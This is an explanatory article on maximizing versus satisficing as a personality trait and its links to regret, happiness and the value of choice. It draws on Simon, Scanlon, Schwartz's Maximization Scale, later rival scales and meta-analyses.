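# Maximizers, satisficers and individual differences in the welfare value of choice

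## What are maximizers and satisficers, and what could choice be worth to each?

Maximizers tend to look for the best available option when they choose, while satisficers tend to take the first option that meets their standard. Psychologists treat this difference as a trait, a fairly lasting tendency that people have to different degrees. They study it partly because a wide choice seems to suit some people better than others.

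Imagine that Ana and Ben each need a new phone from a shop that stocks five models. Ben wants a battery that lasts all day, a decent camera and a price under $400. The second phone he picks up has all of these, so he buys it. Ana wants the best phone for her money. She compares all five, which takes half an hour, and goes home content. A few years later both need another phone, and the shop now stocks 50. Ben again buys the first one that meets his needs, this time the third he looks at, and gives no thought to the other 47. Ana reads reviews for a week, considers 30 models, then gives up and buys the one she liked most. It may well be a better phone than Ben's. But when she sees a colleague with one of the 20 she never looked at, she wonders whether she should have kept going.

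Real people are less tidy than this, and Ben may behave just like Ana when he buys a guitar.

### From Simon's limited minds to a personality trait

Herbert Simon, the American social scientist, drew the distinction in the 1950s to challenge the "economic man" of textbook theory, not to sort people into types. Economic man knows his options, can work out what will follow from each, and can rank all the outcomes on one scale of preference. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people do, or can, make such calculations in any complex choice. He used chess as an example. From a position in the middle of a game, the next sixteen moves (eight by each player) can be played in about 10<sup>24</sup> legal ways, too many for any player to examine. When Simon looked only for a good move in two such positions, he had fewer than 100 lines of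 play to consider in each.

Simon replaced economic man's procedure with a simple one. The chooser starts with a level that counts as satisfactory, then examines options one after another and takes the first that reaches it. Simon called this level the aspiration level, economists call it the reservation value, and we can call it the acceptance threshold. Simon's example was a man selling his house who would accept $15,000. Offers may arrive one at a time, and he may have to answer each before he sees the next, so he sells to the first buyer who offers at least that much.

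The threshold rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a searcher who keeps failing will eventually accept something. Simon likewise said in his 1978 Nobel lecture that aspirations rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall where they are scarce.

Simon named this procedure "satisficing", and wrote in a second paper, in 1956, that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimize. He also thought it a reasonable way for a limited mind to proceed, but only his descriptive claim matters here, and it applies to everyone. On his account, even Ana satisficed, because she stopped at 30 phones when her patience ran out and took what she had found.

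Half a century later, in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (2002), the psychologists Schwartz, Ward and colleagues turned the distinction into a difference between people. They accepted that nobody can reliably find the best option in a complicated world, but wanted to know whether some people try to anyway. To find out, they wrote a 13-item questionnaire, the Maximization Scale. Researchers who use it generally call high scorers maximizers and low scorers satisficers, though the scores run along a continuum and most people fall in between.

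The word "maximizer" changed its meaning when psychologists adopted it. Simon's maximizer was a theoretical agent with unlimited knowledge and powers of calculation, who could easily choose among 50 phones. The psychologists' maximizer is an ordinary person who aims for the best option but often cannot find it. "Satisficer" changed too, and arguably lost part of its meaning. In Simon's account, a satisficer has a threshold and stops when an option reaches it. A low score on the Maximization Scale indicates only that a person does not lean towards maximizing. That person might have a clear threshold or might simply not care much about phones.

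### Why added options might weigh on one and not the other

In standard economic theory, nobody can have too many options. In an example from 2002, a shopper is torn between two CD players and then discovers a third. It may be just what she wanted, and if it isn't, she can ignore it and go back to the first two. Schwartz and colleagues predicted that this reasoning would hold much better for satisficers than for maximizers.

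A satisficer who has already found something good enough can ignore any options the shop adds. If nothing so far has been good enough, the new options improve the chances of finding something that is. A maximizer has to examine every option to be sure of having the best one, and when there are too many to examine, the maximizer is left wondering whether a little more searching would have turned up something better. Ben can judge whether a phone is good enough for him without comparing it with others, but to know whether it is the best, he has to compare it with every other phone in the option set, meaning all the options a person can choose from or is shown.

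If two in every five phones meet Ben's standard and he looks at them in random order, he will examine two phones on average when the shop stocks five, and about 2.4 when it stocks 50. The number Ana examines grows from five to 50.

The calculation assumes that Ben's standard stays the same, but Simon's own account gives a reason to doubt that. If seeing 50 phones makes Ben fussier, so that only one in ten will do, he has to look at 8.5 on average. Schwartz had argued in 2000 that standards rise as options multiply. He also argued that gathering enough information to choose gets harder, and that people come to blame themselves for a poor result because they think they should have found something better among so many options. Customers of a telephone monopoly can blame the monopoly for bad service, but once they can pick their provider, bad service begins to look like their own mistake. None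 of these problems affects maximizers alone, so the 2002 prediction is best read as a matter of degree, with satisficers expected to suffer less from added options and perhaps not at all.

### What choosing can be good for

Who picks the phone is a separate question from how many phones the shop stocks. Ben's employer could hand him a phone, let him pick one of two, or send him to the shop to choose from its 50. What he would gain at each step depends on what choosing does for him.

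Most obviously, choice can lead to better results. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in his lectures *The Significance of Choice*, calls this the instrumental value of choice and illustrates it with a restaurant. Someone who orders from the menu will usually get a dinner he likes, because he knows his own tastes. But he has to know something about the cuisine, and it helps if he is sober and not trying to impress the others at the table. The instrumental value of choosing also depends on who would otherwise choose. In an exotic restaurant, with friends who know the food, he may well eat better if one of them orders for him.

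People may also enjoy or value choosing itself, regardless of the outcome. One person might happily spend a Saturday comparing cameras and feel cheated if someone just handed her the best one, while another would pay to avoid the comparison. This kind of value is not among the three Scanlon names, though he does not claim his list is complete.

Choosing can also express who a person is. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself. She would be more likely to get something she likes if she picked it, but a present he has chosen reflects his feelings for her and his thoughts about the occasion. He calls this demonstrative value, and he also finds it in larger choices, such as which career to follow and how to live. He calls a related kind of value symbolic value. Where adults normally decide for themselves, a person who is not allowed to may take this as a judgment that he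 is incompetent. For that reason Scanlon might order his own dinner after all, even if he gets a worse one.

What a choice expresses can also be a reason not to want to make it. If a friend and a stranger apply for the same job, Scanlon might prefer that someone else decide, so that the outcome need not reflect how he weighs merit against loyalty.

All of this can vary from person to person. Scanlon notes that some people regard a fine for not wearing a seat belt as a real loss of freedom, while he regards the loss as trivial. He calls what a choice is worth to a particular person its "fully individualized value". This depends on how much the person cares about the options, the outcome and being the one who decides, and on how well he or she is likely to choose. It is the value the person ought to put on the choice given these factors, and people can get it wrong about themselves, as Ana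 might if she insisted on seeing all 50 phones and was worse off for it.

Scanlon adds that moral argument about laws and institutions rarely uses such individual values, because nobody knows them. People argue from rough common standards, for instance that it matters a great deal to be able to choose whom one lives with and much less to choose what other people wear. A measure of maximizing could supply only some of the missing information about individuals, because it bears most directly on how a person searches and how they then feel about the result. For example, Ben takes the first decent phone he sees, but he may still be furious if his employer picks one for him.

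### What it means to be better off

Whether Ana or Ben is better off depends on what well-being is, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* describes the three standard theories: hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory. Life-satisfaction theory should be considered alongside them because so much happiness research relies on asking people how satisfied they are.

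According to **hedonism**, well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The week Ana spent reading reviews counts against her choice if she disliked it, and so does every later pang of doubt. The better phone benefits her only to the extent that it gives her pleasure or saves her annoyance.

In **life-satisfaction theory**, a person's life goes well to the extent that she judges it, as a whole, to be going well. She may base this judgment on whatever she cares about. It also depends on how high she sets her standard for a good enough life (*Happiness*, 2011, in the same encyclopedia), so two people who are doing equally well by their own values can judge their lives quite differently. This complicates research on maximizers, who might set high standards for their lives as they do for other things.

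**Desire theory** equates well-being with getting what one wants. The desire must actually be fulfilled, so a pleasant but false belief that it has been is not enough. If Ana wants the best phone and has it, that is good for her even while she doubts that it is the best. Some versions count only the desires a person would have if fully informed.

**Objective-list theory** holds that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people beyond the pleasure they bring and the desires they satisfy. Some philosophers add autonomy, which they describe as living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. If they are right, making some choices is good for a person even when she does not enjoy it and it gets her nothing better.

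Psychologists mostly measure subjective well-being with questionnaires, in which people say how they feel and how well their lives are going. The answers are fairly direct evidence of well-being as hedonism and life-satisfaction theory define it. They are weaker evidence of whether people have what they want or have the goods on an objective list.

### How to read a correlation and a moderator

Many of the findings on maximizing are correlations. A correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures vary together. An *r* of 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and a negative *r* means one tends to be low when the other is high. The square of *r* is the share of variance the two measures have in common.

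Suppose a survey of phone buyers found a correlation of *r* = −0.3 between maximizing and satisfaction with the phone. The two measures would share 9% of their variance (0.3 squared). If both followed the usual bell curve, about 60 of every 100 buyers with above-average maximizing scores would be less satisfied than average, and about 40 would be more satisfied. The correlation would not show what causes what. Maximizing might make people less satisfied with their phones, or people who are hard to please might search longer.

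A moderator is something that makes an effect stronger, weaker or reversed for some people or situations. To claim that added options hurt maximizers more than satisficers is to claim that maximizing moderates the effect of the number of options. A correlation between maximizing and dissatisfaction cannot establish this, as some invented ratings of satisfaction, from 1 to 7, make plain:

| Pattern | Buyers | 5 phones in the shop | 50 phones in the shop |
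|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation without moderation | Satisficers | 6 | 6 |
| | Maximizers | 5 | 5 |
| Moderation | Satisficers | 6 | 6 |
| | Maximizers | 6 | 5 |

A survey taken only in the shop with 50 phones would find the same one-point gap under either pattern. But taking 45 phones off the shelves would help Ana only if there is moderation. Her satisfaction would then rise by one point, and Ben's would not fall.

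## Are maximizers less happy and more prone to regret?

On average, people who score high on the Maximization Scale report a good deal more regret than low scorers and somewhat less happiness. It is harder to tell whether trying for the best makes them unhappy, because most of the evidence comes from questionnaires that people filled in only once.

### Building the Maximization Scale

Schwartz and colleagues asked students to rate their agreement with 42 statements, 33 about maximizing and nine about regret, from 1 to 7. They kept the 22 statements that drew the most consistent answers and seemed to fit the subject, and showed these to 11 advanced undergraduates who did not know the purpose of the research. For every statement, at least seven of the 11 agreed with the researchers about whether it concerned maximizing or regret. After a statistical check on the answers of 1,747 people, the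 researchers dropped four statements, leaving 13 for the Maximization Scale and five for a separate Regret Scale.

A person's score is the average of the 13 answers. In the original samples, scores ran from 1.15 to 6.62, with a median of 3.85. The most direct item is "I never settle for second best." Other items describe habits, such as checking other radio stations while fairly content with the current one, or watching for a better job even when satisfied with the present one. A few describe trouble with choosing. One begins "Renting videos is really difficult" and describes struggling to pick the best one. Later researchers have disputed whether such trouble is part of maximizing.

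The Regret Scale covers how people react after making a choice. One item is about wondering what would have happened if one had chosen differently. Another is about feeling like a failure after learning that a different choice would have turned out better, even when the original choice turned out well. Two of the 13 items on the maximizing scale, about fantasizing about a different life and imagining every other possibility, also grouped with the regret items in the statistical check, so a little of the correlation between the scales may come from overlapping content.

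### What seven groups of people reported

The 1,747 people comprised four groups of students in the United States and Canada, 752 health workers at a one-day seminar, 220 people at a train station, and 120 people at a courthouse waiting to hear whether they would serve on a jury. Most groups also filled in standard questionnaires on well-being or personality. These are the correlations with maximizing:

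| Measure | *r* in single groups | *r* in the groups combined |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Depression | 0.24 to 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Happiness | −0.10 to −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Self-esteem | −0.26 and −0.30 | |
| Optimism | −0.25 and −0.28 | |
| Life satisfaction | −0.27 (one group) | |
| Perfectionism | 0.25 (one group) | |
| Neuroticism | 0.16 (one group) | |

About 67 of every 100 people who score above average on maximizing are more prone to regret than average, and about 58 are less happy than average, according to the same bell-curve calculation used for the phone survey.

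The combined figure for regret somewhat overstates its link with maximizing. The figures for individual groups average about 0.45 when weighted by group size, and the combined figure is probably higher because groups such as students and nurses also differ from one another. The link with happiness was weakest, at −0.10, in the largest student group, 401 students at the University of British Columbia.

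Among people surveyed at the train station, maximizers tended to be more perfectionistic, but perfectionists were, if anything, slightly happier than other people (r = 0.12). Demanding a lot of themselves is therefore unlikely to be why maximizers are less happy.

### Regret as the link

Schwartz and colleagues suspected that regret links maximizing to unhappiness. If so, maximizing should make little difference to happiness among people who are equally prone to regret. A regression that predicts happiness from both maximizing and regret can test this. Its coefficient for maximizing depends on the correlations of maximizing with happiness (−0.25), maximizing with regret (0.52) and regret with happiness (−0.37).

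(−0.25 − 0.52 × −0.37) / (1 − 0.52²) ≈ −0.08

The link with happiness shrinks from −0.25 to −0.08, and the link with depression shrinks less, from 0.34 to 0.19. Psychologists call a third variable that accounts for a relationship in this way a mediator, though the term implies a causal order that the calculation cannot confirm.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A New Look at the Impact of Maximizing on Unhappiness*, found the same pattern in a survey of about 400 first-year students in China. Maximizing and regret had a correlation of 0.45, and the link between maximizing and subjective well-being weakened from −0.27 to −0.03 once they took regret into account.

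They also found that maximizers had slightly more hope for success, meaning that they enjoyed taking on difficult tasks, and that hopeful students were happier. Among students with equal hope for success, the link between maximizing and well-being was slightly more negative, at −0.32. This suggests that hope for success makes up for a small part of what maximizers lose through regret.

### Comparing with other people

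Schwartz and colleagues thought that much regret comes from looking at what others have. A person judging a salary or a restaurant meal has no complete set of alternatives to go through, so the obvious way to tell whether it is the best is to look at what other people got. This would give maximizers, but not satisficers, a reason to compare themselves with others.

To test this, the researchers asked the 401 students in British Columbia about their habits and about one recent purchase of either about $5 or about $500. Maximizers compared themselves more often with others (*r* = 0.30), both those doing better and those doing worse. They had considered slightly more products (0.12), taken longer to decide (0.18) and thought more about how else the purchase might have gone (0.28). They also felt a little less good about what they had bought (−0.16), even after the researchers controlled for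 the students' general happiness (−0.13). These correlations are small and rely on the students' memories. *Unpacking maximizing in consumer choices*, a review of 99 consumer studies published from 2002 to 2023, also describes regret after buying as a frequent result of maximizing.

Students who often compared themselves with people better off reported more regret and less happiness, but those who often compared themselves with people worse off did not report correspondingly more happiness. This pattern held for the students as a whole, so it suggests that maximizers may suffer because they compare upwards more often, but does not establish that each comparison hurts them more.

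The third study was an experiment on that question with 54 students who had scored in the top or bottom third of a larger group on the Maximization Scale. Each spent 15 minutes unscrambling words beside another student, who was secretly working for the researchers and solved either about twice or about half as many puzzles as the participant. Both handed in numbered cards as they went along, so the participant could see who was ahead without being told.

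Maximizers lowered their rating of their own ability by 1.71 points on a seven-point scale when they worked beside a faster partner, and raised it by 0.17 beside a slower one. Satisficers lowered theirs by 0.79 beside a faster partner and raised it by 0.14 beside a slower one. The partner's speed therefore made a difference of 1.88 points for maximizers and 0.93 for satisficers. Bad moods followed the same pattern, but good moods did not change reliably.

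Schwartz and colleagues concluded that such comparisons affect maximizers more, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The difference was statistically significant for maximizers and not for satisficers, which does not show that the two groups differ. The published tests imply a standard error of about 0.8 for the gap between 1.88 and 0.93, so chance could easily have produced it. Among students with a faster partner, the direct comparison between maximizers and satisficers was not significant either.

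### A game designed to produce regret

The fourth study tested regret itself, using a bargaining game called the ultimatum game. The 84 students each played against a computer, which the researchers said was copying real players. In each round, the student had between $8 and $15 to divide and offered the computer a share. If the computer accepted, the money was split as proposed, and if it refused, neither side got anything.

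Each student played ten rounds of the ordinary game and ten of a version in which they learned, after every round, the smallest offer the computer would have accepted. A student who had given away $5 out of $12 might discover that $3 would have been enough. Maximizers should have found this especially frustrating.

Maximizers were less satisfied with their results, even after the researchers controlled for whether the computer accepted the offer. The difference appeared when the computer accepted, with a correlation between maximizing and satisfaction of −0.31, compared with −0.07 when it refused. Peng and colleagues cite a similar result among job-seeking graduates, in which maximizers had better-paid jobs but were less satisfied with them.

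But revealing the smallest acceptable offer did not make maximizers any more dissatisfied than they already were, contrary to the study's main prediction about regret. Schwartz and colleagues suggested that maximizers had protected themselves by bargaining harder. Maximizers offered less than half the money in 48% of the rounds in which they would learn the smallest acceptable offer, and in 36% of the others. As a result, they more often ended up with over half the money. This explanation may be right, and it would fit the idea that maximizers act to avoid regret, but it was devised after the result. Satisficers also became more generous when they were going to learn the smallest acceptable offer, which nobody had predicted.

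### How the findings hold up across many studies

In their meta-analysis *The wellbeing implications of maximizing*, Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2022) statistically combined 683 results from 108 papers, covering 47,245 people. They started from the finding that maximizers have lower well-being and looked for conditions that make this better or worse. They found that maximizers fare less badly when something directs their attention to the process of choosing and away from the outcome. They also expected simpler choices to help, but only some of their measures of complexity supported this.

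In his doctoral thesis, *Going to Extremes*, Belli (2018) reports averages from an earlier, smaller version of the analysis, which combined 196 results from 57 papers. He analysed favourable measures, such as happiness and life satisfaction, separately from unfavourable ones, such as depression, bad moods and regret. Maximizing had an average correlation of −0.10 with the favourable measures (95% confidence interval −0.15 to −0.05) and 0.48 with the unfavourable ones (0.39 to 0.57).

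Much of the second figure reflects regret, so it doesn't by itself show that maximizing makes people miserable. Regret had a clearly stronger link with maximizing than either bad moods or clinical measures such as depression and anxiety. Belli also corrected his figures for measurement error. Unreliable questionnaires weaken the observed correlation, and the usual correction raises it by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. The same correction would raise the original 2002 correlation between maximizing and regret from 0.52 to about 0.75, so the thesis's 0.48 is further below the 2002 result than it first appears.

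The average of −0.10 may, however, understate how badly maximizers on the original scale fare. It combines studies that used the Maximization Scale with studies that used a newer scale measuring only high standards, on which maximizers did better. It also covers different kinds of well-being. After Belli adjusted for other differences between the studies, maximizing had a link of −0.08 with happiness, −0.09 with life satisfaction and −0.16 with optimism, but 0.11 with eudaimonic well-being, a sense of meaning and of fulfilling one's potential. The results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Belli found no sign that researchers had held back unfavourable results.

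Belli also compared countries and found that national income made no clear difference to how maximizers fared. If having many options were the problem, maximizers should do worst in rich countries, where shops stock more. Maximizers had lower scores on the favourable measures in countries with more personal freedom, such as freedom of movement and expression, but not higher scores on the unfavourable ones. This is little more than a lead to follow up, because national averages from 15 countries are a crude guide to how much choice anyone in the studies had.

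In large surveys since 2020, the results depend heavily on how well-being is measured. In *Adaptive aspects of maximizing in times of COVID-19*, Jun, Choi and Kim (2024) found a correlation of −0.21 among 3,493 South Koreans between the Maximization Scale and a ten-question index of well-being, mostly about satisfaction, stress and mood. That is close to the original figure for happiness, in a sample twice as large and from another continent. The respondents were volunteers, 88% of them female and most under 30, surveyed during the first year of the pandemic. Maximizers also took more precautions against infection, and people who took precautions felt better, but this offset only a tiny fraction of maximizers' lower well-being. Jun and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which maximizing had little to do with well-being outside Western societies, so the Korean result does not hold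 everywhere in Asia.

Ma, Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *The Positive Side of Maximization*, used the same 13 items with 2,987 Chinese adults and found that maximizers reported more meaning in life, with a correlation of 0.40. This correlation is surprisingly large, and may come partly from the questionnaires. The meaning questionnaire covers looking for a purpose as well as having one, and people who search for better jobs and partners may well be searching for a purpose too. Maximizing also correlated positively with all five attitudes to time that were measured, including both a warm view of the past and a bitter one. People who tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content would produce such a pattern, since agreeing with any item on the Maximization Scale counts as maximizing.

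A smaller survey, *Maximization strategies in relationship and career enhances life satisfaction through meaning making* (Shim, Shin and Lee, 2024), asked 264 unmarried South Koreans in their thirties and forties how thoroughly they searched for partners and jobs. Those who searched more were slightly more satisfied with their lives (*r* = 0.23 for partners and 0.15 for jobs). Effort may be better spent on finding a spouse or career than on finding a video, although in other studies people who searched hard for partners or jobs were less satisfied.

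### Does maximizing cause the unhappiness?

Schwartz and colleagues assumed that maximizing makes people less happy, but they acknowledged that the influence could run the other way. Unhappy people are likely to be disappointed with much of what they choose. If they blame their choices rather than their temperament, they may try ever harder to choose well, and become unhappier still when this fails to help. Regret could also come first, since someone who dreads hearing about a better option has a reason to look at all of them. Or a lasting tendency to worry, or a spell of depression, might make someone both search more and feel worse.

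The shrinkage from −0.25 to −0.08 cannot show which of these accounts is right. Holding regret constant would shrink the correlation in the same way if a regretful temperament made people both search harder and feel unhappier, while searching itself did no harm. The researchers advised caution here, partly because regret correlates so highly with depression and happiness.

Their figures allow a rough check of whether neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel bad, explains these correlations. Among the 100 Californian students who answered questions about it, holding neuroticism constant changes the correlation between maximizing and life satisfaction from −0.27 to −0.22, and the correlation with regret from 0.36 to 0.33. The correlation with happiness, already weak in this group, goes from −0.17 to −0.10. Neuroticism therefore seems to explain only a little of the links with life satisfaction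 and regret, though 100 students are too few to settle the matter.

The two experiments provide only limited evidence that maximizing itself affects how people react. The researchers decided who sat beside a faster partner and when players would learn the smallest acceptable offer, but not who was a maximizer. Maximizers and satisficers may have reacted differently because of another difference between them.

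The tendency to maximize is fairly stable. When 102 undergraduates took the Maximization Scale four times over nine months, their first scores correlated with their three later scores at 0.81, 0.82 and 0.73. A temporary low mood is therefore unlikely to explain who scores high, but long-standing unhappiness could.

Some of this stability may be inherited. Twin researchers compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share half on average. If the identical pairs are more alike in some respect, genes probably contribute to it. Simonson and Sela (2011) used this method to study a wide range of choices in *On the Heritability of Consumer Decision Making*. They reported large heritable effects on preferences for maximizing, compromise options and sure gains, and suggested that a general disposition to prudence might underlie all three.

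Saad, Sejean and colleagues (2020), in *Are Identical Twins More Similar in Their Decision Making Styles*, gave the Maximization Scale to 27 identical and 40 fraternal pairs of twins. Total scores differed by an average of 6.7 points between identical twins and 9.1 between fraternal twins, on a scale with a range of 78. This difference is modest and the sample was small. The result was significant on a one-sided test but would not have been on the more usual two-sided test. In a second study, identical twins were also more alike in how much information they looked up before choosing a hotel, which is harder to attribute to how people fill in questionnaires.

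Such comparisons assume that upbringing makes both kinds of twins equally similar. Time's *Spend Too Much For Those Shoes?*, a magazine article on the work of Simonson and Sela, objects that people expect identical twins to think and behave alike, and that the twins may live up to this expectation. Even if the trait is partly genetic, the genes that make people maximize might also make them unhappy. Researchers could help rule this out by testing whether, within identical pairs, the twin who maximizes more is also the less happy one.

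Studies that follow people over time can show whether maximizing precedes changes in well-being. Shim and colleagues describe a Chinese project in which maximizing predicted a greater sense of meaning in surveys, longitudinal studies and experiments. Jun and colleagues describe another in which student maximizers gained more eudaimonic well-being, which helped them adapt to college. Both projects concern meaning and fulfilment, where maximizers tend to do well anyway. Neither shows whether people who start out as maximizers later become less happy or more regretful.

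## Which part of maximizing goes with regret?

Regret is linked mainly to finding choices difficult, more weakly to searching through many options, and only a little to wanting the best. The Maximization Scale combines all three in one score, so high scorers' regret does not show that aiming for the best leads to regret. Psychologists have proposed more than a dozen other measures and definitions since 2002, and maximizers appear regretful under some and quite content under others.

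### Three kinds of item in one scale

Factor analysis is a statistical method that sorts questionnaire items into groups, called factors, according to how alike people's answers to them are. Schwartz and colleagues found three such groups in the Maximization Scale but used only the total score. Nenkov, Morrin and colleagues (2008), in *A short form of the Maximization Scale*, repeated the analysis on ten sets of answers from North America, Italy and China, and gave the factors the names that later researchers use:

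- High standards (three items), such as "I never settle for second best."
- Alternative search (six items), such as expecting to try out many relationships before finding the perfect fit.
- Decision difficulty (four items), such as "I often find it difficult to shop for a gift for a friend."

The total score therefore depends mostly on search and difficulty, which supply ten of the 13 items. This matters because people who score high on one factor often don't score high on the others. Rim, Turner and colleagues (2011), in *Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures*, gave the scale to 539 students at Ohio State University. Search correlated 0.32 with difficulty and 0.17 with high standards, while high standards and difficulty correlated only 0.06. Someone who insists on the best but chooses quickly can get the same total as someone who would accept any decent option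 but finds it hard to choose.

Nenkov and colleagues, including Schwartz, proposed a six-item version with two items for each factor, and advised researchers to look at the three factors separately as well as at the total score.

### What the rival scales count as maximizing

Other psychologists wanted to remove whole factors. In *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) argued that maximizing means pursuing the best option, and that several of the original items are about something else, such as struggling to write a letter. They kept the three high-standards items and added six, including "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes."

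Lai (2010), in *Maximizing without difficulty*, wrote a new scale because of how business students in Norway responded to the original. Hardly any of them scored as maximizers, yet many said they considered themselves maximizers. They found the everyday matters in the items too trivial to be worth the effort. Lai's five items mention no particular situation and leave out decision difficulty.

In *The Maximization Inventory*, Turner, Rim and colleagues (2012) kept search and difficulty as parts of maximizing but dropped high standards, because the items they wrote to measure high standards did not form a coherent group. They also wrote the first separate scale for satisficing.

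*On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (Cheek and Schwartz, 2016) reviewed 11 scales, including one that Dalal and colleagues published in 2015. Dalal's group removed the two search items from Diab's scale and defined maximizers as people unwilling to lower their standards.

| Scale | Items | High standards | Alternative search | Decision difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximization Scale (2002) | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
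| Nenkov and colleagues | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diab and colleagues | 9 | Yes | Two items | No |
| Lai | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turner and colleagues | 34, including 10 on satisficing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dalal and colleagues (2015) | 7 | Yes | No | No |

The choice of scale can change the conclusion even within one group. Diab and colleagues gave both their own scale and the original to 191 students. Scores on the original correlated at 0.45 with regret, 0.24 with neuroticism and −0.24 with life satisfaction. Scores on their own scale correlated at 0.27 with regret and practically not at all with the other two.

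### Regret and well-being, factor by factor

In *What does it mean to maximize?*, Cheek and Goebel (2020) measured regret in 279 people online, who answered both the original scale and newer, longer scales for each factor. The table compares their results with those of three earlier studies. It shows correlations with regret, except in the studies by Rim's and Turner's groups, where the correlations are with a tendency to worry about decisions and try to avoid regretting them.

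| Study | People | High standards | Alternative search | Decision difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nenkov and colleagues, six-item version | 61 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Rim and colleagues | 428 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Turner and colleagues | 370 | | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Cheek and Goebel, items from the original scale | 279 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Cheek and Goebel, newer scales | 279 | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

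Difficulty has the strongest link to regret in every study except the smallest, and search has a moderate link in all of them. The link between high standards and regret is less consistent. When Nenkov and colleagues gave the 13-item and nine-item versions to other participants, high standards had a correlation with regret of 0.51 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Groups of about 60 people are too small for precise estimates, but these results are a reason not to conclude that the link is zero. Lai's scale, which mixes high standards with search, had correlations with regret of 0.03, 0.16 and 0.16 in three Norwegian samples of 551 to 2,003 people.

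Rim and colleagues found a similar split on other measures. Students who searched a lot or found choosing difficult tended to put decisions off more (*r* = 0.36 for search and 0.43 for difficulty) and had less self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to handle tasks (−0.21 and −0.30). Students with high standards did not procrastinate more (0.04) and had more self-efficacy (0.40). They were also happier (0.38) and very slightly more optimistic (0.10).

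The result for happiness comes from only 112 students, and other researchers have not found the same. Nenkov and colleagues found almost no link between high standards and happiness, and scores on Diab's scale were unrelated to life satisfaction. High standards seem to do little harm, but the evidence that they make people happier is weak. Cheek and Goebel add that aiming for the best may go with good outcomes in the United States and worse ones in Western Europe and Japan.

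### Do people with high standards search more?

If a questionnaire measures maximizing, high scorers should put more effort into finding the best option. Rim and colleagues tested this with a card game. In each of five rounds, a student saw two unlabelled decks on a screen and could draw as many practice cards as they liked from each, to learn how many points it tended to give. The student then chose one deck to play for points. The researchers promised $50 to anyone who finished in the top 5%.

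The 124 students in the analysis typically drew about 15 cards before choosing. Those who scored higher on search or difficulty drew more (*r* = 0.32 and 0.28, respectively). The number of cards drawn was not reliably related to scores for high standards (0.09) or scores on the scale by Diab and colleagues (0.05). Rim and colleagues concluded that high standards do not belong in a measure of maximizing.

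The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. The researchers told every student to aim for as many points as possible, which may have hidden differences in how much they would otherwise have wanted the best. People who say they search a lot would also be expected to draw more cards. With 124 students, the gap between 0.32 and 0.09 is only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

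Diab and colleagues had reached the opposite result by asking people what they did or would do. In one of their dilemmas, a buyer finds the right car at the right price but in the wrong colour, and can take it, wait, or go to other dealers. Their own scale predicted the more demanding answers better than the original scale did. It was also a better predictor of how much effort students said they had put into past decisions, such as choosing a college (0.21 versus 0.08). Perhaps people with high standards like to think of themselves as thorough, or perhaps they are thorough about cars and colleges but see no point in being thorough when drawing practice cards.

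Both sides also rely on imprecise scales. Rim and colleagues checked how well each scale distinguishes between people at different levels, and found that the items on search and high standards are least precise for the people who maximize most, and work poorly for roughly the top 16%.

### A goal and a strategy

Cheek and Schwartz tried to settle the matter by defining maximizing before measuring it. They went back to Simon, whose economic man wanted the best option and examined every alternative to find it. In their model, a maximizer must both have the maximization goal of choosing the best option and pursue it through the strategy of alternative search. If Ana wants the best phone but simply buys the one a consumer magazine ranks first, she has the goal without the strategy, and Cheek and Schwartz would not call her a maximizer.

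They also separate the goal from high standards. Ben could insist on a phone as good as Ana's and still be a satisficer, because he would stop at the first one that met his standard, while Ana would keep looking in case there was a better one. Dalal and colleagues disagree, holding that maximizers differ from satisficers only in their standards.

Cheek and Schwartz do not include difficulty in their model. Even a keen maximizer can choose easily among three phones if one is better than the others in every way. Comparing hundreds of phones is hard, so difficulty may be a result of maximizing. It may also be a cause, because people who find a choice hard may take it more seriously and try harder to get it right. Cheek and Schwartz also say regret can result from maximizing or cause it. They predict that the unhappiest people will be those who have the goal and follow the strategy but lack the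 ability or time to succeed.

This model is easier to defend than the one Rim's and Turner's groups proposed. Wanting the best is part of what "maximizing" means, so a definition should include it. Rim's group also removed high standards partly because they correlated positively with well-being, while the factors the group kept did not. A scale built this way will tend to make maximizers look unhappy, regardless of how wanting the best affects people.

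No existing scale measures only the goal of choosing the best. Cheek and Schwartz recommend the seven-item scale by Dalal and colleagues, which includes "No matter what I do, I have the highest standards for myself." A satisficer with high standards could agree with that. Cheek and Goebel found that scores on the scale correlated slightly more strongly with aiming for very good results (0.59) than with aiming for perfect ones (0.50), although they had expected the reverse. Some of the evidence that wanting the best is harmless may therefore show only that having high standards is harmless.

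### Decision difficulty as indecisiveness

Psychologists were studying people who find choosing hard long before the Maximization Scale existed, and they called the trait indecisiveness. Cheek and Goebel suspected that decision difficulty was the same trait. One item on Turner's difficulty scale reads "I usually have a hard time making even simple decisions," and one on a standard indecisiveness scale reads "It is hard for me to come to a decision."

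In two studies, 336 and 279 people completed both scales. The correlations between difficulty and indecisiveness were 0.85 and 0.89, and rose to 0.93 and 0.95 after correction for measurement error. Wanting the best was unrelated to difficulty in either study (−0.01 and −0.07), and search was weakly related to it (0.20 in both). In a factor analysis of the first study, the items on difficulty and indecisiveness formed one group, while those on wanting the best and on search formed two separate groups. In the second study, people also chose meals from three menus, and those who scored high on either scale found the choices somewhat harder.

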